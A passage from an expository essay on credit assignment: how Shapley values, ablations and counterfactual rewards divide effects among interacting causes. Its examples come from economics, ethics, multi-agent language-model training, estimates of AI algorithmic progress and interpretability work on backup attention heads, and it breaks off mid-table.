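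Researchers disagree on whether important tokens should get more weight. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, hide passages of a model's reasoning and give more weight to those whose absence makes the answer less likely. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives less weight to tokens with higher counterfactual sensitivity. Both papers propose improvements to GRPO. Either method could be a good training rule, but their weights would contradict each other if read as explanations of which tokens mattered.

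Credit for learning differs most from credit for explanation when the agent has finished learning. If the agent opens the two-step lock every time, both actions have an advantage of zero, and their Shapley values are also zero when the baseline is the agent's own policy. Those zeros are correct for learning, because the agent should change nothing. To explain why the lock opened, someone would have to replace each action with a wrong one, which would show that the agent needed both.

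## Whether the shares must add up to the whole effect

Credits must add up to the whole effect only when the purpose is to divide a fixed sum. When it is to choose an action or describe a mechanism, requiring them to add up can do harm. A bank that has to account for every dollar of a change in its forecast needs credits that sum to that change. But credits of zero are harmless for an agent that has mastered the two-step lock, even though they fall short of the lock's reward of 1.

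### When marginal products use up the output

Economists call the amount that one more unit of an input would add to output its marginal product. If a firm pays every unit of every input its marginal product, nothing obvious guarantees that the payments will equal the firm's output. Euler's theorem, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, gives the condition. Suppose that multiplying all inputs by any number t multiplies output by t^k. Then

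sum over all inputs of (amount × marginal product) = k × output

This follows from raising every input by 1 percent, which raises output by about k percent. Interactions are negligible for such a small change, so the rise in output is the sum of what each input's increase adds separately. Each increase adds 1 percent of the input's amount times its marginal product.

Under constant returns, k is 1 and the payments use up output exactly. If output is x times y, doubling both inputs quadruples it, so k is 2. With five units of x and six of y, output is 30. One more unit of x would add 6 and one more unit of y would add 5, so paying every unit what it adds gives 30 to x and 30 to y. The firm would owe 60, twice its output.

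If output is instead the square root of the product of the two inputs, returns to scale are constant. Output is about 5.48, and each input earns half of it. Removing either input still reduces output to zero. The payments add up to total output because returns to scale are constant, and they would do so however strongly the inputs interacted.

### A partnership that cannot pay its members enough

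Suppose two partners each decide whether to work. Each one who works adds $100 to the firm's income, at a personal cost of $60 in effort. Both should work, since together they would produce $200 at a cost of $120. But they can observe only the firm's total income, and they always divide all of it between them.

No way of dividing the income makes both partners want to work. If one stops, income falls from $200 to $100. To deter both from stopping, the rule must cut each partner's pay by at least $60 when either one stops, or $120 in total. But the firm loses only $100, so the partners can't lose more than that between them.

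Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies this problem in general. Its opening theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) summarises it, is that no contract that gives all of a team's output to its members can get them to choose the efficient levels of effort. The theorem applies when people can vary their effort by small amounts. At the efficient level, the last bit of each person's effort adds exactly as much as it costs, so each person must receive the full value of what they add. With two partners, that takes two dollars of pay for every extra dollar of income. This argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Border points this out in *Moral hazard in teams* and then gives a proof for the other rules.

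Strong complementarity can help when effort is all-or-nothing. If the firm earns $200 when both partners work and nothing otherwise, an equal split is enough to keep both working, since either would lose $100 by stopping. But if partners can reduce their effort slightly, the theorem applies to complementary work too.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outside owner, so that the partners' pay doesn't have to add up to the firm's income. For example, the owner could pay each partner the firm's whole income minus $100. Each partner gets $100 when both work, but if one stops, both get nothing and the owner keeps the remaining $100. A partner who stops now loses the full $100 that the firm loses.

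The theorem concerns rules based only on joint output, whereas the Shapley value also uses what each smaller group would have produced. This extra information doesn't rule out free-riding in general for complementary work, although *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a paper on training teams of language models, says that it does. Shapley shares do rule it out in the first partnership, where a partner who stopped would get nothing. But in five times six, let x and y be two people's efforts. Raising x from 5 to 6 raises output by 6, but it raises that person's Shapley share by only 3½, from 14 to 17½. If the extra effort costs that person 4, they would lose by making it even though the team as a whole would gain.

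Fair shares can lead people to choose a worse option even when every option is free. Suppose a programmer can either use a colleague's code, which gives a product worth 100 but leaves the programmer nothing to add, or write a new version worth 1. The Shapley value gives the programmer 0 for the better product and 1 for the worse one. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) proved in *It Pays to Brag?* that every rule has this fault if its shares add up to the whole effect, it gives nothing to people who could not contribute under any option, and it satisfies Shapley's additivity axiom or a weaker version of it. Such a rule must ignore the options the programmer turned down, so it can't reward choosing well.

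Shares can add up to the whole without causing this problem. Doron-Arad and Mossel also give a rule that divides the value equally among everyone who could have contributed under some option. The programmer would then get 50 for the better product and ½ for the worse one. This rule gives up additivity, and it works because the better choice takes no extra effort. If it did, half of its value might not be enough to make the programmer choose it.

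### Teams of agents with one reward

Designers of multi-agent reinforcement learning face the partners' problem when several agents earn a single reward. But the credits are only signals for training, so no budget limits them. One common signal is the difference reward:

difference reward = team's reward − team's reward if this agent had taken a default action

If the agents act at the same time, the subtracted term doesn't depend on what this agent did. Any change in its action therefore changes its credit and the team's reward by the same amount, just as the owner's fixed deduction of $100 leaves each partner with the full effect of working. As with ablation, two agents that need each other both get full credit, and two that can replace each other get none.

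*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes Wolpert and Tumer's 2001 version, which replaces the default with an average over the agent's usual actions and keeps the other agents' actions fixed. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to estimate the reward the team would get from each of those actions. These credits don't generally sum to the team's reward either.

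Additive value decomposition models the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent. This is easy to estimate but leaves out interactions. Suppose a team wins only if its two agents choose different actions, and both currently choose at random. Every action wins half the time, so the best additive model gives all actions the same value and neither agent learns to prefer one. Deshmukh and colleagues handle a game of this kind by adding terms for pairs of agents.

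When agents act in turn, credit can give them the right incentives and still add up to the whole effect. Deshmukh and colleagues credit each agent with how much the team's expected reward changes when its action becomes known. These changes telescope, so they sum to the expected reward after all the actions minus the expected reward at the start. In a test on programming problems, their method lost 61 percent less reward during training than a method that gives every agent the same credit.

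Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared difference rewards with Shapley values in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*. Teams of three GPT-5 agents discussed patients with rare diseases. The researchers used each kind of credit to choose the most valuable remarks from 30 cases, turned those remarks into written advice, and gave the advice to teams working on other cases.

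| How they chose the remarks | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from a judge model | 39% | 75% |
| Difference rewards | 40% | 74% |
| Shapley values | 35% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues found that Shapley values gave more credit to remarks that helped the team agree than to remarks that settled the diagnosis. But they converted all three kinds of credit into shares with a fixed sum before choosing, so the experiment can't show whether it matters that the shares add up.

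Shapley credit did better in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), where four small language models searched a collection of documents for contradictions. Before training, 33 percent of the contradictions they reported were real. Training on a shared team reward lowered this to 15 percent, while training with Shapley credit raised it to 58 percent, because each agent was penalised for its own false claims. The comparison didn't include difference rewards, which would also penalise false claims. The four credits also summed to four times the team's score, because He and colleagues multiplied each share by the number of agents and mixed in the team's score.

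Credits that aren't designed to add up to the whole effect can also work better than a shared reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had one model write notes and another use them to solve a maths problem. It credited the first model with the improvement over what the second achieved alone. On one standard test, this beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 points for all four models trained with the GRPO algorithm, but results on other tests were mixed. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced single messages with alternatives and reran the rest of the conversation. On the same test, its two-agent team reached 82.8 percent, against 74.5 percent with a shared reward.

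A shared reward can be enough, however. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents without estimating any agent's contribution, and the organisations' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. So individual credit often helps but isn't always necessary, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of making the shares add up to the whole.

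A method's name is a poor guide to whether its credits add up to the whole effect. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its credit as Shapley-based but calculates only the loss from removing each agent. *Compositional RL* (2026) uses the same loss to estimate the Shapley value with less computation. This estimate is least accurate when agents interact strongly. For example, *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) shows that removal can undervalue a discovery that several attempts share, while the Shapley value divides its full worth among those attempts.

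### Alice, Bob and two buttons

People in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can, usually credit an action with the difference it makes. Critics say this leads to bad decisions when people act together. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press either a green button or a red button once. Each press of the green button saves two chickens from life on a factory farm. The red button saves three in total, but only if both press it.

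| Chickens saved | Bob presses red | Bob presses green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses red | 3 | 2 |
| Alice presses green | 2 | 4 |

Alice goes first and is almost certain that Bob will press red. If he does, pressing red saves three chickens and pressing green saves only two, so she presses red. Bob now faces the same choice and presses red too. Each can truthfully claim to have saved three chickens, because neither press would have worked alone. The claims sum to six, but Alice and Bob saved only three chickens. They could have saved four by both pressing green.

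Shapley shares seem to solve the problem. Alice gets 1½ if both press red, but 2 if she presses green, whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so if both maximise their shares, they press green and save four.

That success depends on the numbers. Suppose the red button saves five chickens instead of three, so both should press it. If Alice expects Bob to press green, her share is 0 for red and 2 for green, so she presses green. Bob reasons the same way, and they save four. The shares add up in every case, but Alice and Bob still choose the worse plan.

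Defenders of counterfactual credit reply that Alice and Bob should compare joint plans instead of evaluating one choice at a time. In the original example, pressing green together makes a difference of four and pressing red together makes a difference of three. The defenders are right, which is why dividing the credit differently doesn't reliably help.

Shapley shares can also mislead someone whose decision is the only one still open. If Bob has already pressed red in the original example, Alice should press red and save three. But her share would be 1½ for red and 2 for green, so if she maximised her share, she would save only two. The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection to an earlier essay on Shapley values, and Sempere (2020) quotes it in *Shapley Values II*. Ord suggested applying the Shapley value only to decisions that are still open and treating the others as fixed circumstances.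 Sempere worries that people could then manipulate each other by committing early. For example, a donor might promise money to a favourite charity to attract another donor's money.

### Too many rescuers, or none

Redundant efforts create the opposite problem. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post that defends Shapley values, considers three teams that each have an independent 50 percent chance of developing a vaccine. A commenter on the post supposes that success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

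| Teams that try | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

A team that expects both others to try would add only 1 to the expected value, at a cost of 2, so it should stay out. If all three expect this, nobody tries and the net value is zero. If they use Shapley shares, each gets a third of 7, which is more than 2, so all three try and the net value is 1. The best plan is for one or two teams to try, and they can find it by talking to each other.

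Another reader replies that a share larger than its cost shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, so donors should compare the share with what their money could achieve elsewhere. That comparison helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The third team's share is about 1.17 per unit of cost, while its attempt adds only 0.5, so a donor using Shapley shares would still fund the team over an alternative that returns 1.1.

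Credit also depends on whose actions count as causes. Suppose a bus driver drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and delivers the passengers early. Early arrival required both the fall and the rescue, so the driver seems to deserve half the credit under the Shapley value and all of it under the but-for test. One response is to count only people pursuing the same goal and treat the driver's mistake as part of the circumstances.

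Half is correct only if the fall would have been harmless without Superman. If early arrival is worth 1 and a crash is worth −100, the driver's Shapley value is −49½ and Superman's is 50½. The but-for test gives the driver 1 because it covers only the case where Superman is present. Averaging over different combinations has an advantage here because it reveals the risk of a crash, which luck had hidden.

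### Parfit's miners

In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit criticised what he called the share-of-the-total view, which holds that when several people produce a benefit together, each is responsible for an equal share of it. Parfit imagined four people who can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. In one version, one of the four could instead save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would take the empty place. In another, the rescuer could save fifty others alone, but nobody could take the empty place.

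| Rescuer's choice | Lives saved in all | Equal share | Difference made | Shapley value, counting unused options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: join the platform | 100 | 25 | 0 | 26 |
| First case: save the ten | 110 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Second case: join the platform | 100 | 25 | 100 | 62½ |
| Second case: save the fifty | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In both cases, equal shares favour the wrong choice, while measuring the difference a person makes, compared with doing nothing, favours the right one. Sempere argues that the Shapley value also favours the right choice, and it does in the last column. But that calculation gives the rescuer credit for being able to save ten or fifty people alone, even after joining the platform. If it included only what people actually did, the four people on the platform would each get credit for saving 25 people, and Parfit's objection would also apply to the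 Shapley value.

Parfit's view has difficulty with redundant causes. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed the victim, neither shot changes the outcome. The Shapley value assigns half of the death to each shot. Parfit instead held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. His account keeps the effect of each act at zero and assigns the death to the pair, much as MacLeod and colleagues report an interaction without dividing it.

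### When credit describes a mechanism

Attributions for a neural network should add up to the whole effect mainly so that no part of it is counted twice or left out, since there is usually no fixed sum of money to divide and nobody to motivate. Comparing the total with the whole effect is a useful check on a calculation, but forcing the attributions to add up can remove information a researcher needs.

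For example, removing either input to a two-input AND loses the whole effect, so the two losses add up to twice the effect. If a researcher rescales the losses to sum to the whole effect, each input gets ½, just as it would if each contributed half the effect on its own, and the shares no longer show that the inputs depend on each other.

In GPT-2 small, the losses from removing each of the eleven name heads separately add up to only about half the loss from removing them all together. This shortfall suggests that some heads back up others. Roughly doubling each separate loss would make the total match, but it would hide the shortfall, and the doubled numbers would no longer measure the effect of removing each head. Reporting the separate losses alongside the joint loss keeps the shortfall visible and requires only one extra ablation.

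## What each cause is compared with

The loss from removing an attention head depends partly on the baseline, which is what a researcher puts in its place. Changing the baseline for one cause affects the credit of other causes if they interact, but not if their effects simply add. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input ½. With a baseline of 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid because each divides up the change from a different starting point.

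In five times six, both inputs have so far started at 1. For other starting values, the Shapley value is

credit to x = (5 − baseline of x) × average of 6 and the baseline of y

and the same formula works for y with the roles reversed. The credit to x therefore depends on where y started.

| Baseline of x and y | Credit to x | Credit to y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
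| 1 and 1 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 and 1 | 3½ | 22½ | 5 |
| 10 and 1 | −17½ | 37½ | −25 |

With a baseline of zero, each factor gets 15. The factors in 2 × 15 or 1 × 30 would also get 15 each, so the shares don't determine the factors. In the last row, x falls from 10 to 5 and its credit is negative. The interaction is also negative, so the two inputs now count as redundant, although the output is still their product.

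The choice of comparison prompt can have the same effect in a language model. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answering "Austin" requires both the Dallas signals and the capital signals, as in a simple AND. If a researcher compares this prompt with one about the capital of the state containing Oakland, the capital signals are the same in both, so the Dallas signals get all the credit. If the second prompt instead asks for the governor of the state containing Dallas, the capital signals get all the credit.

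### What to put in place of a component

Researchers who ablate part of a network usually replace that part's value with zero, its average over a collection of texts, its value on another text chosen at random (resampling), or a constant optimised to keep the model's performance as high as possible.

Two invented components show how much these can differ. The first outputs 10 on half of all texts and 12 on the rest, and the model's answer should equal that number. The second outputs −1 or 1 equally often, but a later layer squares the output, so the answer should always be 1. The intact model makes no errors, and the table gives the average squared error after each kind of ablation.

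| Replacement | Component that outputs 10 or 12 | Component that outputs −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 122 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled value | 2 | 0 |
| Optimised constant | 1 | 0 |

Setting a component to zero assumes that zero represents the absence of a signal. The rest of the network learned to work with a value of about 11 from the first component, and most of the error of 122 comes from removing that constant. Replacing the component's value with its average keeps the constant and removes only what varies from text to text. This assumes that later layers respond sensibly to an average, which is false for the second component. Its average is 0, a value it never produces, so the ablation causes an error even though the component's sign has no effect on the answer.

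Resampling uses only values that the component produces, but a value from another text can be misleading. In the first column, the random value is wrong by 2 half the time, and the error is twice as large as with the average. Using an optimised constant avoids both problems because it measures the damage that remains with the best possible fixed substitute. But each set of components needs its own constant, and the result depends on which measure of performance the constant is chosen to preserve.

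The last three methods also depend on the collection of texts. If every text is a request for a capital, the signals that represent the request hardly vary, so they get almost no credit. Zero ablation would show that the model depends on them, but also on many other constants that may be of no interest. To study the request signals without zero ablation, a researcher has to include texts that request other things.

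### Inputs that never occur apart

Even if each replacement value is realistic, the combination may not be. This matters for SHAP, which has to estimate a model's output when it knows only some of the inputs. There are two main versions:

- The interventional version keeps the known inputs at their actual values and draws the others from the data, ignoring any relation between the two groups.
- The conditional version averages the output over cases in which the known inputs have their actual values, so the other inputs take values that go with them.

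Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are statistically independent.

*Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) describes a video channel that uploads another channel's videos without permission. A model predicts revenue from the two channels' videos, which are always identical. Suppose we represent each video by a number that averages 0 and is now 1, and the model's prediction is the copy's number.

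| Method | Credit to the original | Credit to the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Gao and Zhao's measure | 1 | 0 |

The interventional version gives the original no credit because the model ignores that input. In the conditional version, either number is enough to predict the output, as in an OR, because knowing one reveals the other. Gao and Zhao think the original deserves all the credit, and their measure gives it that. They calculate each input's share of the variation across all predictions by replacing the input with a fresh random draw and updating any inputs that depend on it. Changing the original also changes the copy, which has no variation of its own.

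Data can't always show which inputs depend on which. In another of Gao and Zhao's examples, two fair coins each give −1 or 1, and the model outputs the second coin's value. If the coins are independent, the first explains none of the output. But the second value could instead be the first multiplied by a third, hidden coin. The recorded values would have the same distribution, but changing the first coin would always change the output.

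Defenders of the interventional version call it true to the model. If a bank's program never uses an applicant's postcode, an explanation of the program should give the postcode no credit, however well it predicts income. An applicant who wants to know which answer on the form affected the decision also needs this version, because the conditional version can lead them to change an answer that the program ignores.

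The other side wants explanations that are true to the data. A biologist may train a model on two genes that are almost always active together, and the model may use only one of them by accident of training. Crediting only that gene would describe the model accurately but would be misleading about the disease. The conditional version can also help detect indirect discrimination, because it credits sex when a model uses only occupation, if the two are related.

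Defenders of the conditional version also object that the interventional one tests impossible cases. Suppose two inputs are always equal, and both change from 0 to 1. One model outputs the first input, and another outputs the first input plus 100 times the first input minus the second. The models agree on every case that can occur, but the interventional Shapley values are 1 and 0 for the first model and 101 and −100 for the second. The calculation sets one input to 1 and the other to 0, and the training data did not determine what either model should do in that case.

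This objection is serious when the explanation is meant to describe real cases, but the conditional version requires an estimate of how the missing inputs depend on the known ones for every combination, which is difficult with many inputs. When inputs always move together, it is simpler to treat them as one cause. The pair then gets a credit of 1 in both models.

### Computing power or better algorithms

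Researchers have argued for years over how much of AI's progress came from more compute (the calculation used to train a model) and how much from better algorithms. The research organisation Epoch AI and its collaborators made the early estimates using Shapley values.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected 124 image classifiers and fitted a formula that predicts a classifier's accuracy from its compute, its training data and its year of publication, a proxy for the quality of algorithms. They used the formula to calculate each factor's share of the improvement from one classifier to another. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did much the same for 231 language models. The table gives some of the results, with compute and data combined under "scale".

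| Improvement | Algorithms | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Images: AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% |
| Images: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 75% |
| Language: recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| Language: recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 19% | 81% |
| Language: first transformer in the data (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 95% |

(An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, largely replaced it.)

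Both teams also estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling. Ho and colleagues found that it halved about every eight months, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of the progress is slightly under two-thirds, whereas scale's share is 60 to 95 percent by their Shapley values. The results differ partly because the first calculation divides the growth in effective compute, while the Shapley values divide the improvement in the models' predictions.

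Early results suggested that such estimates depend on the comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy on images halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved every 0.7 months. An old program can easily reach an easy target with more compute, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so better algorithms appear to account for nearly all the gain there. Ho and colleagues warned that they had never directly observed a gain as large as 22,000-fold, and that their estimate ignored any tendency of algorithms to work better at larger scales.

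### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this tendency directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers with 3.6 million parameters and undid improvements one at a time. Most had small effects. When they undid four improvements together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute to reach the same performance. Multiplying the four separate effects would have predicted 3.43 times as much.

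On a logarithmic scale, the four separate losses add up to more than four times the joint loss, as expected of complementary causes. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part in a new system therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

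They then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. To match the transformer's performance, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute in the smallest runs and 26 times as much at a more demanding level of performance. Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2025 gave a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The move from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, together accounted for 91 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both gains grow with scale at the sizes of the largest models.

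The measured rate of progress depends on the reference point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while the same models' advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

Compute and efficiency multiply, so using a logarithmic scale would resolve the dispute if a new method multiplied effective compute by the same factor in every training run. The dispute remains if that factor grows with the size of the run. Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 10 in a small training run and by 10,000 in a run with 100 million times as much compute. Effective compute is the compute the old method would need for the same result, and the table counts it in factors of ten.

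| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small run | 0 | 1 |
| Large run | 8 | 12 |

Together, the new method and the larger run add 12 factors of ten. The method alone adds 1 and the scale alone adds 8, so the interaction adds the remaining 3. The method's share ranges from 8 to 33 percent, depending on how much of the interaction is credited to it, and its Shapley value is 21 percent. Progress would have been 4 factors of ten smaller without the new method and 11 smaller without the larger run. People can disagree about which of these losses to quote while agreeing on every entry in the table.

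Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations per training run. The gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold. Forethought argues that this drop may understate how much algorithms depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, but other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute.

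### The same formula with two starting points

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, later looked for differences between companies by analysing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Their formula adds separate terms for compute, progress shared by all companies, each company's own methods and whatever was particular to each model.

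They applied the formula to two kinds of progress. The best model improved, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and the smallest model from a major company that could score at least 15 percent shrank, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
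| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute gets more than all the credit in that comparison. Minitron 4B used about a fiftieth as much compute as Flan UL2, so compute gets negative credit there. Someone who wants to build the best model should draw different lessons from these figures than someone who wants a cheap one.

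Mertens and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the variation in scores across models. Compute explained 32 percent of that variation among all 809 models and 45 percent among the 122 from major companies. As with Sober's fields of corn, these shares depend on which cases the researchers include.

The formula has no term for an interaction between compute and methods, so it can't represent a gain that grows with scale. But Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute became more effective over time and found no statistically significant change. That result is only weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues' claim, because transformers had already replaced LSTMs in most language models before the study period began.

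### Replies and a third cause

In a reply, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a member of the team behind the 2024 estimates accepts that much of the measured progress may come from using a few innovations at ever larger scales, but objects that Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ operations and drew conclusions about 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues' own checks support this objection. A revised version of their paper lowers the estimated gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Changing the difference between the two trends by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations, gives anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

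The reply also concedes a problem with the 2024 study, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. Scale also can't explain all of the progress, because models had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

Better data may explain part of the remaining "algorithmic progress." Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this term is a misleading name for whatever progress is left after accounting for compute. Solow's residual has the same weakness. Beren does see signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for example through reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning also required models good enough to learn from it.

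*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from Dwarkesh Podcast, measured the effects of training recipes and data separately. The team trained small models on combinations of seven recipes and seven collections of text, published between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would, and better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores, and the team concluded that the two mostly don't interact.

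That conclusion holds for test scores but not for compute. If the gains multiplied, the newest recipe and data together would be worth about 44 times as much compute as the oldest, but the team's joint estimate is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, and the team suspects that better recipes mainly helped by making much larger runs possible, because they kept training from breaking down or running out of memory. Better recipes and more compute would then be strong complements, and a comparison between small models would miss most of what the recipes contributed.

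### Choosing the comparison

When someone can change a cause, the natural baseline is its state after the change. A loan applicant who could pay off a debt needs to know what the program's decision would be without that debt, not with the average applicant's debt. When nobody is about to change anything, the question often implies a comparison. Explaining why a model answered "Austin" instead of "Sacramento" requires comparing the prompt with one about another state, while explaining why it named a city instead of a governor requires comparing it with a different question about the same state.

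Proposals to regulate AI also imply different baselines. Some would cap the compute used in any training run. Their designers worry that better algorithms would soon make the cap useless, so the relevant gain is how much those algorithms improve results at fixed compute. Forethought concludes that a cap would be more effective than the usual estimates suggest. Other proposals would let compute grow while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought expects these to be less effective than their supporters hope, because a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes harder to overlook as training runs get larger.

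Even a baseline that suits the decision doesn't determine what else would change along with the cause. The 155-fold estimate holds compute at 10¹⁸ operations but keeps the algorithms that researchers found while compute was growing. If compute had stayed at that level, researchers might have searched harder for methods that work well at that scale, and they would have had less reason to develop methods that help only in larger runs.

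## How much interaction trained neural networks contain

The choice between methods of assigning credit matters only if causes interact. If the effects of a network's components were additive, then noising, denoising, the Shapley value and integrated gradients would all give a component the same credit, provided they used the same baseline.

### Comparing joint and separate removals

The cheapest way to find out is the check from MacLeod and colleagues, which compares the loss from a joint ablation with the sum of the separate losses. For two components, the difference is exactly the interaction:

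interaction = sum of the separate losses − joint loss

For a larger group, the difference is the sum of the joint effects of all the sets within the group, counting each pair once, each set of three twice, and so on. Positive and negative effects can therefore cancel out.

Repeating the test on smaller groups can reveal interactions that cancel out in the larger group. In the earlier example of an AND plus an OR, the four inputs pass the test as a group. But removing both inputs of the OR lowers the output by 1, although removing either one alone doesn't change it. If every subgroup passes, the components don't interact, but there are usually too many subgroups to test, so researchers choose the ones they have reason to suspect.

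*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which identified the name circuit in GPT-2 small, reports a failure of additivity. The model has twelve layers of neurons. Knocking out any one layer except the first left the model good at supplying the right name, but knocking out all eleven later layers together made it unable to do the task. Someone who tested only one layer at a time would have concluded that most of them hardly mattered.

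### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues mainly studied attention heads, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They found three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. To check whether they had missed any others, they replaced the outputs of all three with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5 percent.

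After the main heads were removed, other heads took over, and Wang and colleagues labelled the eight most influential as backups. Four of these had already behaved much like the main heads before the removal. The other four were more varied, and two of them had been copying the wrong name. Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find these backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a ranking based on single ablations places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

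Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player plays. In each test, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much the later layers added to the logit of the original answer.

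In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 add more to the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. For ablations in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost logit. But much of this compensation came from late layers of neurons rather than from backups. These layers normally push down the logit of the leading answer, and they pushed it down less after an ablation had weakened it. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, this accounted for almost all the compensation.

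Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = what the head was adding to the logit − what the logit loses without the head

If a head adds 0.5 and removing it causes a drop of only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that some basic kinds of head, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, were not repaired.

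### Backups, opponents and rescaling

Self-repair can mean that a head has a backup, which starts contributing when the head stops, or that it has an opponent, a component that always subtracts part of what the head adds. For a head that adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, the table compares a perfect backup with an opponent that subtracts 0.7.

| Logit of the right answer | Head with a backup | Head with an opponent |
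|---|---|---|
| Both components present | 1 | 0.3 |
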